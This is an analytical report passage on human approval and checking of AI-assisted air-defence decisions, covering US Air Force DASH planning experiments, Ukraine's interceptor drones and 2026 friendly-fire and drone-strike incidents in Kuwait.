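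Some of these errors were easy to correct. Henley reports that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. A program could also reject every infrared weapon when the sky is cloudy, without taking any of the operators' time. But such a rule catches only foreseen mistakes, and it needs an accurate weather report.

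The speed figures vary too. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations sixteen times faster than people. By Claude's figures, the software took 8 seconds and people took 16 minutes, which is 120 times as long. Since the software also wrote more plans in that time, it produced plans 400 times as fast. The Air Force has not explained the gap between 16 and 400.

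### Why people did badly in the third round

In the September round, fewer than half of the plans made by people were valid, compared with 97 per cent of those from the best software tool. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled ship or investigating a strange radio signal. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The crews had about 20 pages to read beforehand, and under pressure they forgot or misremembered some of it. They also worked with unclassified approximations of the networks and weapons data they normally use.

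The software received the same documents, but the company behind the best tool had first put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its program. The time of under a minute presumably excludes that work, and somebody would have to repeat at least part of it whenever the weapons or the commander's guidance changed.

The comparison is also between the best tool and people in general. The Air Force has not published scores for the other tools or for the best human crew, or said how many plans it judged. The 97 per cent score could reflect a single bad plan in 33. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the software's plans "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point.

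The result is still useful, because operators in a real raid would also be under stress and a program that stores every missile's range would help them. But an air defence crew normally works with its own weapons and has practised the task many times, so the gap between 48 and 97 per cent probably overstates what it would gain.

### What checking costs

Claude concluded from the July round that a person would "for the foreseeable future" have to check that the plans were viable. No published account gives the time these checks took, so the following calculation assumes one minute per plan.

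The software writes ten plans in 8 seconds, and a person then spends 10 minutes checking them. That makes 608 seconds for ten checked plans, or about 61 seconds each. The staff took 16 minutes over three plans, or 320 seconds each. The 400-fold advantage has fallen to about fivefold. In general, the advantage is

320 / (0.8 + c)

where c is the number of seconds it takes to check one plan and 0.8 is the software's time per plan.

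| Assumed time to check one plan | Time for ten checked plans | Advantage per plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 seconds | 400-fold |
| 10 seconds | 1 min 48 s | 30-fold |
| 1 minute | 10 min 8 s | 5-fold |
| 2 minutes | 20 min 8 s | 2.6-fold |

Even if the software wrote the ten plans instantly, its advantage with one-minute checks would rise only from 5.26 to 5.33. With two-minute checks, the commander would wait longer for ten checked plans than for the staff's three. The calculation somewhat understates the software's advantage because it assumes that nobody needs to check the staff's plans. Adding a minute to check each of those would raise the advantage to about sixfold.

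A commander who needs only one usable plan can stop checking at the first good one. If 70 per cent of the plans are good, and the checks are reliable and take a minute each, this takes 1.4 checks on average, or about a minute and a half including the software's 8 seconds. But the commander then loses most of the benefit of having ten options. In July, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at a minute each would take 100 hours, so in practice people would look at the top of the list and trust the software's ranking for the rest.

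Checks are not fully reliable either. Suppose the person catches only half of the bad plans and approves every good one. If 70 per cent of the plans are valid, about 18 per cent of those approved will be bad. If 90 per cent are valid, the figure falls to about 5 per cent. A crew that already receives plans in seconds would benefit far more from the algorithm change that Henley mentions than from any further gain in speed.

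In a separate experiment, the Air Force Research Laboratory found evidence that people often fail to catch bad advice from AI, which fits the earlier findings on automation bias. Participants in an intelligence task had to decide whether something unusual in the data justified a change of plan. They knew that the AI made mistakes and that they should check it. When its recommendation was wrong, they did much worse than people who had no AI. It made no difference whether they saw the recommendation from the start or only after reviewing the material themselves.

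### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026, the Air Force linked the three tasks from 2025 into one sequence, so that each program's output became the next one's input. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia says that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time. This is one crew's recollection, and the crew also had a week's practice by then.

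Sochia's figure is close to the fivefold advantage calculated above and to the sevenfold gain from the first round. The tasks differ, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, both reported gains that include people's time are between fivefold and sevenfold, while the much larger figures are for software alone.

Linking the programs can also compound their errors. If three programs are each right 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the final plan is right 73 per cent of the time. A person could check the output after each step, but that would mean three checks per plan. The Air Force has not published validity figures for this round. Ohlund told reporters that the analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous results (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

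A US Space Force officer led the crew in another round in July 2026. This time the rules of engagement changed while the crews were working. That is a useful test for air defence, where a commander may tighten the rules during a raid because friendly aircraft are returning. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for how well the crews or the software performed.

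The Air Force has measured workload in at least two rounds but has published no results. According to Henley's release, researchers collected workload data in the July 2025 round, and a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows specialists analysing such data a year later. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part in the 2026 rounds, said that a well-designed combination of people and software can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". That is plausible for someone who no longer has to search through spreadsheets, but a battle manager who completes six assignments in the time otherwise needed for one also has six sets of recommendations to judge. Only the unpublished data could show whether the work became easier as well as faster.

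### An operator with seconds

The crews in DASH had minutes for each problem, whereas the operator in the time-budget example has 80 seconds to approve engagements with twenty drones. If software took the first 8 seconds to write a plan, an operator approving engagements one at a time could approve 9 instead of 10. That loss is small and probably avoidable, since a version of Pandey and Muniraj's software took much less than 8 seconds.

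Checking is the bigger problem. Suppose the software proposes one plan for all twenty drones and the operator spends a minute checking it, or 3 seconds per drone. The check ends at second 68. If the operator then rejects the plan, the remaining 12 seconds are enough to approve one engagement. An operator who knows this has a strong reason to accept a doubtful plan.

It would make more sense to do most of the checking before the raid. Planning software could propose which weapon to use against each type of drone, in clear weather and in cloud, and specialists could spend hours looking for mistakes like the infrared one. During the raid, the operator would only have to judge whether each object was hostile and whether anything made the standard choice unsuitable. Fast software is useful here because it lets the specialists work through many more situations.

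The DASH experiments provide little evidence about the judgement that would remain with human operators. In the July 2025 round, the software received targets that had already been identified. A plan could therefore count as valid because it chose the right missile, even if the target in a real raid might be a friendly jet. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, then the squadron's director of operations, told DefenseScoop that the scenario was mainly offensive, with aircraft flying into enemy territory to attack and then leaving. It also included some air defence weapons, such as the Army's THAAD missile batteries.

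Officials also use "human on the loop" in a sense that differs from its usual meaning for weapons. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund uses it for an arrangement in which a computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and a person "will then just make some final decisions". If no weapon can fire without that final decision, a human is still in the loop under the usual definition.

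All the rounds were simulated, and in 2025 the staff had to introduce weather effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The published accounts describe no decoys, forged tracks or other attempts to deceive the software. An enemy who discovered that a program ignored cloud could choose to attack on cloudy days, so an error that is rare in a test could become common in war. Ohlund said that none of the tools from the September round was ready for operational use. He also said that writing such plans was only one of 13 steps towards an order that forces could carry out.

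Future rounds could measure how well crews check the software's plans, and this would not require live flying. The organisers could mix plans with known faults, including some that target friendly aircraft, with good ones. They could then count how many faulty plans the crews approve when they have ten minutes and when they have ten seconds.

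## Ukraine's interceptor drones

Ukraine's air defence crews face real massed attacks, unlike the DASH crews, who planned for simulated fights. Russia launches more than 500 drones on some nights, according to Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026). Ukraine stops many of them with interceptor drones, small aircraft that fly at an attacker and explode next to it. The cheapest models cost less than $1,500. Most interceptors need their own pilot, which limits how many attackers the defence can engage at once.

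### From sensor to crew

Radar gives the longest warning. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* describes a Swedish radar aircraft that can track targets 300 to 400 kilometres away, and ground radars with ranges from about 10 to 100 kilometres. Radar coverage has gaps, especially near the ground. The commander of an interception company, call sign "Varshava", says Shaheds sometimes fly as low as 100 metres. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026), he describes drones that were almost overhead but did not appear on radar because trees and terrain hid them.

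Microphones help to fill these gaps. The Sky Fortress network has about 14,000 sound sensors, which cost $400 to $1,000 each (NATO, 2026). Even at the higher price, all the sensors together would cost less than three Patriot missiles, which UNITED24 Media prices at $5 million each. Sky Map software combines data from the sound sensors and radar, and uses AI to detect threats and guide the defences, according to Al Jazeera's *What is the Ukrainian anti-drone system Sky Map*.

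Data from dozens of radars goes to situation centres, where representatives of different units sit together, coordinate the crews and choose between the available defences. Each interceptor crew covers its own zone and receives the radar picture for it. Machine-gun crews work in a similar way. ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026) describes a commander who follows the raid on a tablet, where a circle marks the airspace that his unit protects.

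### What the pilot does

An interceptor crew has three or four members. The pilot flies the interceptor, a navigator follows the target's track and helps the pilot find it, and the others prepare the drone for launch. Reuters reports that a crew has only a few minutes after a Shahed appears on its radar before the Shahed moves out of range. The pilot steers towards the dot on the radar screen until the Shahed is visible on the interceptor's camera, then flies at it and sets off the charge.

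Many flights fail because the pilot never sees the target. Borys, who commands three crews near Kharkiv, told Reuters that they launched ten interceptors one night and did not find a single Shahed. On another night, fog made them abandon the mission. The Kyiv Independent's *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense* (2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale.

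The camera also gives the crew a second chance to identify the target. They launch the interceptor at a radar track, but the pilot sees the object before destroying it and could still turn away from a friendly aircraft.

### How many drones get through

Nearly all the published interception rates come from Ukrainian officials, and Reuters could not verify the ones it reported. The table combines the Reuters figures with those in Murdoch (2026), *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*, Vivdych (2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, and Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. The jet-powered drones are new, faster versions of the Shahed that Russia began using in large numbers in summer 2026.

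| Period in 2026 | Type of drone | Share stopped | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | All long-range drones | Just over 85% | Air force data, compiled by the charity Come Back Alive |
| By April | All long-range drones | 90% | Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister |
| September | Jet-powered | About 55% | President Zelensky |
| October | Jet-powered | Nearly 60% | General Staff |
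| One week in late November | Jet-powered | 77% | General Staff |
| The same week | Other drones | 91% | General Staff |
| Early December | Jet-powered | At least 80% | Mykhailo Drapatyi, commander-in-chief |
| Early December | Ordinary Shaheds | 95 to 100%, depending on weather | Drapatyi |

The official figures do not always agree. Fedorov gave an interception rate of 90 per cent in April, but air force data for March showed that more than 1,000 of about 6,500 drones got through, so the rate that month was at most about 85 per cent. For October, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 Shaheds, similar drones and decoys. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives a much lower total. Decoys may explain part of the gap.

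The interception rate can also rise without many fewer drones getting through. In September, Russia launched 2,730 jet-powered drones, or about 640 a week, and Ukraine failed to stop 45 per cent of them, or about 290 a week. In the late November week, Ukraine stopped 77 per cent, but Vivdych reports that 255 still got through, so Russia must have launched about 1,100.

Interceptor drones accounted for 30 per cent of the drones Ukraine destroyed by the end of winter, according to Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, the air force's commander of unmanned air defence (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). By April, he put their share at 40 per cent. Their share of all drones launched would be lower, since not every drone is destroyed. On some nights, jamming stops nearly half of the drones launched, according to an air force spokesman.

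### One pilot for each target

Interceptor drones' batteries run down quickly, so crews have to wait close to the attackers' route. Air Force Times gives a range of roughly 25 kilometres for the Sting, a common interceptor. A raid that passes through one region therefore meets only the crews stationed there, even though Reuters counts about a thousand crews in total, or two for each drone on a night with 500 attackers.

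Suppose ten Shaheds cross a crew's zone side by side. They stay within reach for 5 minutes, and each chase takes 3 minutes. A pilot has time for only one chase, so stopping all ten would take at least ten pilots, or 30 to 40 people with their crews. If half of the chases failed, sending two pilots after each Shahed would still let a quarter of them through.

If software flies the interceptors during the chase, and an operator needs 8 seconds to choose a target and commit an interceptor to it, one operator can commit 15 interceptors in 2 minutes. With a 3-minute flight, any interceptor launched in the first 2 minutes can arrive in time. Crews may be able to launch them that quickly, since Ukrainska Pravda reports that they can launch several dozen of the helicopter-like type within a short period.

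The supply of interceptors could then become the limit. Ukraine was making about 1,000 a day in January, roughly one for each crew Reuters counted in April. An operator who used 15 in two minutes would exhaust 15 crews' share of a day's production.

Jet-powered drones are harder for both pilots and software to intercept. *Ukraine tests interceptors to down Russian jet-powered Shaheds* (Culverwell, 2026) gives their top speed as 600 kilometres an hour. If an ordinary Shahed flying at 200 kilometres an hour takes 5 minutes to cross the zone, a jet-powered one takes 100 seconds, less than the 3-minute chase. The fastest interceptors usually reach only 300 to 400 kilometres an hour, according to ABC News, so better steering would not help them catch a jet-powered drone that had already passed. By late August, Ukraine had tested four faster models but was not yet producing them in large numbers.

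### Letting software finish the attack

In June 2026, Fedorov announced an interceptor that flies most of the mission by itself. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони почали самостійно збивати "Шахеди"*, the operator watches the targets in real time, chooses one and gives the order to attack. The software then flies the interceptor to the target, recognises the Shahed and homes in on it. The system had passed a combat trial in the Kharkiv region, and Fedorov said Ukraine was increasing production.

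In the last seconds of an interception, onboard software can keep the target in view even if the pilot's video link fails. It also avoids the link's delay. If the picture reaches the pilot a fifth of a second late, an ordinary Shahed has already moved 11 metres and a jet-powered one up to 33 metres.

Fedorov said that the system automates 95 per cent of the interception. RBC-Ukraine does not explain how he measured this or report how many hits and misses there were in the trial. The figure is also a poor measure of human control, because the operator still chooses the target and orders the attack, though these tasks may take only a few seconds.

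However, the operator gives the order before the interceptor's camera has seen the target. If the radar track turns out to be a friendly aircraft, the software has to recognise this, unless the operator is also watching the video and can call off the attack. Ukrainska Pravda describes a different goal among manufacturers, an interceptor that reaches and identifies the target by itself and attacks once it receives a command. The operator could then look at the picture before deciding, but the link to the interceptor would have to work just before the attack.

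### One person directing several interceptors

Ukraine has several ways to get more out of each operator, but they are at very different stages.

| Arrangement | Status in 2026 | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted interceptor | In wide use | Finds the target, flies the approach, sets off the charge |
| Remote piloting | In use by some top pilots | The same, from anywhere in the country |
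| Interceptor that finishes the attack itself | Combat trial reported in June, production increasing | Chooses the target and orders the attack |
| LITAVR, a "fully autonomous" interceptor | Announced in July | Unclear from the announcement |
| One operator for a whole sector | An expert's forecast in November | Decides which interceptors or crews take which targets |

Cherevashenko told Reuters that remote pilots connect over the internet and can switch instantly between interceptors in different regions. Local staff set up the drones and antennas. A skilled pilot in a quiet region can help with a raid hundreds of kilometres away. This makes better use of pilots, but each can still fly only one interceptor at a time, against one target.

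Bogdan Dolintse, a researcher on unmanned aircraft, expects operators to move from flying single drones to managing the defence of a sector. In InternetUA's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі можуть перейти до мережевої системи управління* (2026), he describes an operator who sees all the targets and allocates interceptors and crews to them. Later, the interceptors would also exchange data with one another. The operator's job would then resemble weapon-target assignment in the research systems, where operators must also judge many tracks quickly.

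*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has put a single operator in charge of a raid by five bomber drones to save manpower. A single operator would probably find it harder to manage several interceptors, because each target is moving and stays within reach for only a few minutes.

### Automated gun turrets

Machine-gun crews have even less time than interceptor pilots. Faster Russian drones can cut the crews' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*), which is less than the eight seconds one approval takes in the time-budget example. A self-aiming turret could still fire in time, but a person would have to identify the target before it came within range.

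UNITED24 (2026), the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, reports that more than 12 Sky Sentinel robotic turrets were protecting Kyiv by October 2026, and another eight were due in the surrounding region. It says robotic turrets have already shot down jet-powered drones. The word "robotic" does not indicate whether a human is in the loop or on the loop.

The turrets' results are also uncertain. The defence ministry said turrets in its private air defence project had shot down more than 60 targets. But Vivdych (2026) points out in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv* that the ministry had given the same figure for all the private teams two weeks earlier. Even if turrets shot down all 60, that is less than 1 per cent of the 7,143 attack drones and decoys in the ministry's October count.

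### Fatigue, training and mistakes

Interceptor crews work through the night, and the crew that Reuters visited had brought energy drinks. The best evidence on fatigue comes from drone operators more generally. Swedish Defence University's *Human in the Loop* (2026) describes interviews by Olga Matveieva and Vasil Navumau with twelve drone operators in active combat. Matveieva and Navumau found that the drone systems became less reliable when operators were exhausted and recovered when operators could rotate and rest. Much of the work was maintenance, repair and coordination, which software that only flies the last approach would not take over.

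Manufacturers told the Associated Press (carried by ABC News) that building enough of the new fast interceptors and training people to fly them could take up to six months. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is fielding more drone-hunters than ever* that a free simulator now includes two interceptor models, so operators can practise before the real drones arrive.

Official statistics cover successes much more fully than errors. The ministry's October count lists eleven categories of Russian weapons that Ukraine intercepted, but no failed launches, mistaken targets or friendly losses. Their omission is not evidence that there were none. It can also be hard to establish what caused a particular explosion. After one attack near Kyiv, official channels attributed a blast to a Russian drone, while witnesses told the Associated Press that it came from a Ukrainian air defence rocket.

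### More automation or more pilots

Fedorov supports automation mainly because it lets the defence respond faster to massed attacks. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and copying software is faster than training a pilot. Honcharuk makes the most ambitious proposal in an interview with The Economist, which the trade site DroneXL (2026) retells. He imagines walls of interceptors that need no pilots and launch automatically when radar detects an attack.

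Varshava, the company commander, would give higher priority to having enough crews to cover most of the routes that Russian drones use, which he says is already possible, and to an interceptor that works in all weather, "even if, at first, it is piloted". In the meantime, his battalion is expanding the simplest piloted systems.

Varshava and Fedorov disagree partly about weather. Varshava thinks bad weather could hold back automation, while Fedorov told Reuters that automated guidance would make interceptors more effective in bad weather. Who is right probably depends on the sensors. Software that uses only an ordinary camera has the same trouble with fog as a pilot, but guidance that uses radar data could bring the interceptor much closer to its target before it needs the camera. Better tracking would help pilots too. "We just need better radar," a pilot called Phoenix told Air Force Times,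 and Dolintse argues that interceptors should not have to search for targets themselves.

Events in the spring support Varshava's view that more crews and flights can achieve a lot. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 per cent from February to March, and the interceptors' share of drones destroyed grew from 30 to 40 per cent by April. This was before Fedorov announced the automated system. But the gains did not last once Russia turned to jet-powered drones in the summer, and neither more pilots nor better software could make the existing interceptors fast enough to catch them.

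Drapatyi says that F-16s now shoot down 40 per cent of the jet-powered drones, although Ukraine is short of missiles for the fighters. The presence of these crewed aircraft makes full automation riskier. An object flying at 200 kilometres an hour is unlikely to be a fighter, but at 600 kilometres an hour it could be either a jet-powered Shahed or the F-16 chasing it. Interceptors that launched at every fast radar track would need a reliable way to tell the two apart.

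## Kuwait, March 2026: a drone missed and three friendly jets shot down

Kuwait had the mix of fast drones and friendly fighters that makes automatic fire risky in Ukraine. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran struck back with missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, an Iranian drone that US radar had not detected hit a command post at Port Shuaiba and killed six American soldiers. About 21 hours later, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters by mistake. Requiring an operator to approve each shot could not have helped against the undetected drone, but it is meant to catch the kind of misjudgement that led Kuwaiti forces to fire on the F-15Es.

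### A port with little protection against drones

Port Shuaiba is a working seaport south of Kuwait City. According to the Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), US commanders moved an operations centre there from Camp Arifjan, a nearby Army base, before the war to spread out forces that Iran might attack. KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026), which carries an ABC News report on the Army's inquiry, states that intelligence did not point to the port as a likely target and that planners thought its role as a petroleum hub would make Iran less likely to attack it. Officers told the Associated Press that the generals who carried out the plan knew the port lacked drone defences and was increasingly likely to be attacked.

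| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February, 22:00 | The first air attack alarm sounds |
| That night | Small quadcopter drones hover over the port, and some blow themselves up nearby |
| 1 March, 07:00 | A third alarm sends the troops to their bunkers |
| 09:38 | The loudspeaker announces "all clear" |
| Just before 10:00 | A drone hits the roof of the command post, with no alarm |
| 2 March, 07:03 | Three F-15Es go down over Kuwait |

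ABC News' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* (2026) reports that the site had bunkers, blast walls and a loudspeaker alarm, but the command post had only a tin roof. The nearest American air defence was a Patriot battery near Camp Arifjan, more than 16 kilometres away and poorly suited to shooting down drones. According to two officials cited in International Business Times UK's *US Officials Question 'Makeshift' Facility in Kuwait After Troop Deaths* (2026), the port had none of the American systems that are built to stop rockets and mortar shells and can also intercept drones. Kuwaiti interceptors were reportedly in the area, but it is not known whether anyone used them. A Pentagon spokesman replied to early criticism that the post had six-foot walls, but the drone came through the roof.

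The warning system had worked earlier that week. During one alarm before the strike, about 60 troops sheltered in a concrete bunker while a ballistic missile flew overhead, according to survivors' accounts from CBS News, relayed by International Business Times UK. After the all-clear, they took off their helmets and went back to work. Some soldiers then heard a "unique sound" for about 10 seconds before the explosion, which killed six people and wounded 35.

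ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) reports that a US official identified the drone as a jet-powered Shahed. Its speed that morning is not public. If it flew at 600 kilometres an hour, the top speed reported for Russia's version, it was about 1.7 kilometres away when the soldiers first heard it. In the time-budget example, one approval and the interceptor's flight together take 28 seconds. At that speed, a radar would have had to detect the drone at least 4.7 kilometres away to leave time for even one shot.

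The port is about 104 kilometres from the Iranian border, a distance a drone at that speed would cover in 10 minutes. The drone may still have been in Iran when the all-clear sounded. Even if an all-clear is correct about the attack that has just ended, it can be out of date 20 minutes later.

Its reliability also depends on the sensors behind it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a drone is already on its way, and the radars show nothing. The chance falls to about 2 per cent if the radars detect 90 per cent of such drones, but only to about 15 per cent if they detect 30 per cent. The troops had already spent more than two and a half hours under cover and could not stay there for the whole war, but a commander who knew the radars' coverage was poor could have sent fewer people back indoors at once.

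### What the Army found, and what soldiers dispute

The inquiry's report is nearly 400 pages long, with more than 50 pages entirely blacked out. Army investigators found that neither radar nor any "other defensive measures" had detected the drone. They also concluded that the Army had made "every effort" to prevent casualties, and that all US bases in Kuwait had "layered defense capabilities" against ballistic missiles and drones. In the visible parts of the report, they commend soldiers for their response and do not recommend disciplining anyone.

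According to the Army's findings, the air defences never had a target. The day after the strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said that a projectile made its way past air defences (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), which could suggest that they tried to stop the drone and failed.

Some of the strongest evidence against the claim of "every effort" comes from sworn statements in the Army's own report. Several soldiers said they had tried to get a counter-drone system for the port in the days before the strike, and one wrote that the Army had answered that it was "not a priority" there. Another said a unit had asked for overhead cover for the command post, but the materials went to another location. Soldiers who saw the quadcopters thought they were being used to test the defences and watch how people reacted to the alarms. Major Billy Key told the Associated Press that he had reported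 this up the chain of command and knew of no action that followed.

The Army's conclusion is easier to defend for the region as a whole. According to its report, Iran launched hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of attack drones, and American and allied forces intercepted most of them. There was not enough equipment for every site. But that means somebody ranked Port Shuaiba below other places, and the soldiers complain that the ranking was wrong and that nobody revised it after the quadcopters appeared.

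The missing counter-drone system might not have saved the post. Such systems usually have their own sensors, but one designed for quadcopters might have failed against a fast jet-powered drone. The Army does not intend to release technical details of how the drone escaped detection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian drone evaded US detection systems in deadly attack in Kuwait*, so outsiders can't tell whether it flew below the radar's coverage, returned too weak an echo, or appeared in the raw data and was filtered out as clutter.

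An official told ABC News that the inquiry was meant to establish the facts rather than to look for wrongdoing. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was among the wounded, has filed a whistleblower complaint with Congress and wants an outside investigation.

### Why no approval arrangement would have helped

The defenders had no track of the drone at Port Shuaiba, so an operator had no engagement to approve or veto, and fully automatic weapons would have had no target either.

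When sensors detect only part of a raid, how much human approval weakens the defence depends on how many drones the sensors detect. In the time-budget example, one operator can approve 10 engagements individually, while group approval or automatic fire can cover all 20 drones. Suppose the defence sends one interceptor after each target it engages, and each interceptor succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The table shows the average number of drones stopped.

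| Drones detected, out of 20 | Each engagement approved singly | Group approval or automatic fire |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 14 |
| 16 | 7 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 16 drones, a better radar would not help if an operator must approve each shot, because approvals already limit how many drones can be shot down. With 10 or fewer, removing the operator gains nothing, and the money would be better spent on sensors. Ukraine used thousands of microphones to detect low-flying drones, but these would be harder to place around Port Shuaiba because the direct route from Iran is over the sea.

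### Who shot down the F-15Es

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, published a short statement the same day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). It attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. The statement does not specify the numbers involved in the Iranian attack or whether the Kuwaiti fire came from the ground or the air.

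Many people first assumed that a ground-based missile had shot down the jets. By 3 March, people familiar with the incident no longer considered this the leading theory and suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, an American-built fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The War Zone cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 fired three missiles while several Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Ynetnews reports that in June CBS News, citing two sources, also attributed the shootdown to Kuwait's air force.

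The visible damage fits a fighter's missile better than a large one fired from the ground. One video shows an F-15E flying straight and level until a fairly small explosion. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) explains that the F-15E has no sensor to warn of an approaching heat-seeking missile, so its crew might not try to evade one. The F/A-18 can carry the heat-seeking Sidewinder, which has a 9.4-kilogram warhead, compared with 20 to 40 kilograms for the radar-guided alternatives. According to The War Zone, the damage and the survival of all six aviators suggest shots from behind with small missiles, though ground fire remains possible. A video that appears to show the F/A-18 attacking was still unverified when The Aviationist published *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026).

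A Kuwaiti fighter most likely shot down the jets, based on unnamed sources and some circumstantial evidence, but neither government has published a finding that confirms this. *Why Modern Militaries Still Struggle with Friendly Fire* (Abraham, 2026), a review of such incidents dated 7 December, repeats CENTCOM's original description and gives no conclusion from the investigation. Kuwait's military said soon after the shootdown that it had taken "joint technical measures", but did not explain them.

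If one pilot did fire all three missiles, the losses probably came from a single wrong judgement that the whole group was hostile. Even if a pilot mistook friendly jets for hostile ones 1 time in 100, the chance of three independent mistakes would be only one in a million. Approving targets as a group at a console carries the same danger, because one mistake could affect every target in the group.

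### The checks that should have protected the jets

A fighter pilot on an air defence mission has two main ways to identify an unknown aircraft. The first is an electronic "friend or foe" query, which the F/A-18 sends automatically when its radar detects a target. A friendly aircraft replies with a code that changes over time. Without a friendly reply, the second step is to fly close enough to see what the aircraft is.

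Nobody has publicly explained why these steps failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine could not establish whether the F-15Es had their equipment switched on. The Aviationist could not establish which codes were in use, or whether the aircraft shared a data link that would have shown each crew where the others were. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an aircraft that is "just flying" has shown no hostile intent, even if it does not reply, and that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft.

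How strongly a missing reply suggests that an aircraft is hostile depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to answer. If 1 friendly jet in 50 fails to answer and hostile aircraft never give a valid reply, silence is 50 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. If two allied air forces have loaded different codes and half of the friendly replies fail, silence is only twice as likely from a hostile aircraft. A pilot who learned to trust the system when failures were rare could badly misjudge a missing reply when they are common.

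A visual check is more reliable but slower. A pilot gaining on a target at 100 metres per second takes 80 seconds to close from 10 kilometres to 2, and in that time a drone at 600 kilometres an hour flies another 13 kilometres. The pilot therefore has a reason to skip the check if the target might be a fast drone heading for a city. It is not known whether the Kuwaiti pilot faced that pressure. The pilot fired from behind at jets flying straight and level, which suggests there may have been time to look.

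Checking a track's identity matters most during a raid. The prior odds that any track is hostile are high then, and they can be enough to put a silent friendly jet over the firing threshold. Crews are also least willing to spend time on the check during a raid.

If the press accounts are right, a person already controlled each shot over Kuwait. A rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing unless it also required evidence from another source, such as a visual check or confirmation from a controller who knew where the American jets were.

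### No known role for AI

There is no published finding that AI or automated target identification contributed to either event. The Army's inquiry report on Port Shuaiba mentions radar and "other defensive measures" and does not attribute the failure to software, but so much of the report is blacked out that software cannot be ruled out as a cause. In the leading account of the F-15E losses, a pilot fired the missiles. The automatic "friend or foe" query is an exchange of codes, not AI, and it is not known whether it worked that morning.

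New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the shootdown to the dangers of automated weapons. It leaned towards blaming a Kuwaiti Patriot battery and asked why the software had not recognised the jets. But it presented no evidence that software had misidentified them, and acknowledged that the cause could have been software, human error or both. Later reports that an F/A-18 was responsible also weaken the case for a Patriot.

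### The Navy's loss over the Red Sea

Fifteen months earlier, in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was preparing to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for a threat, specifically a Houthi missile according to New Lines Magazine. Both aviators survived.

The Navy released its investigation of this case on 4 December 2025. Abraham lists three contributing factors: too little joint training, weak internal checks, and a lack of cohesion among the naval units. All three concern how people worked together. An aircraft returning to land should be among the easiest to identify, because the carrier's crew expects it. A sailor who checked the supposed missile against the carrier's list of returning jets would have had good reason to object, if the list was at hand and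 the ship's officers were used to being challenged.

The Gettysburg and the jet also belonged to the same navy, whereas the aircraft over Kuwait came from two countries' air forces, so any shared codes, data links and habits had to work between them. Investigators could reasonably look for poor coordination, but the Navy's findings cannot show that it caused the F-15E losses.

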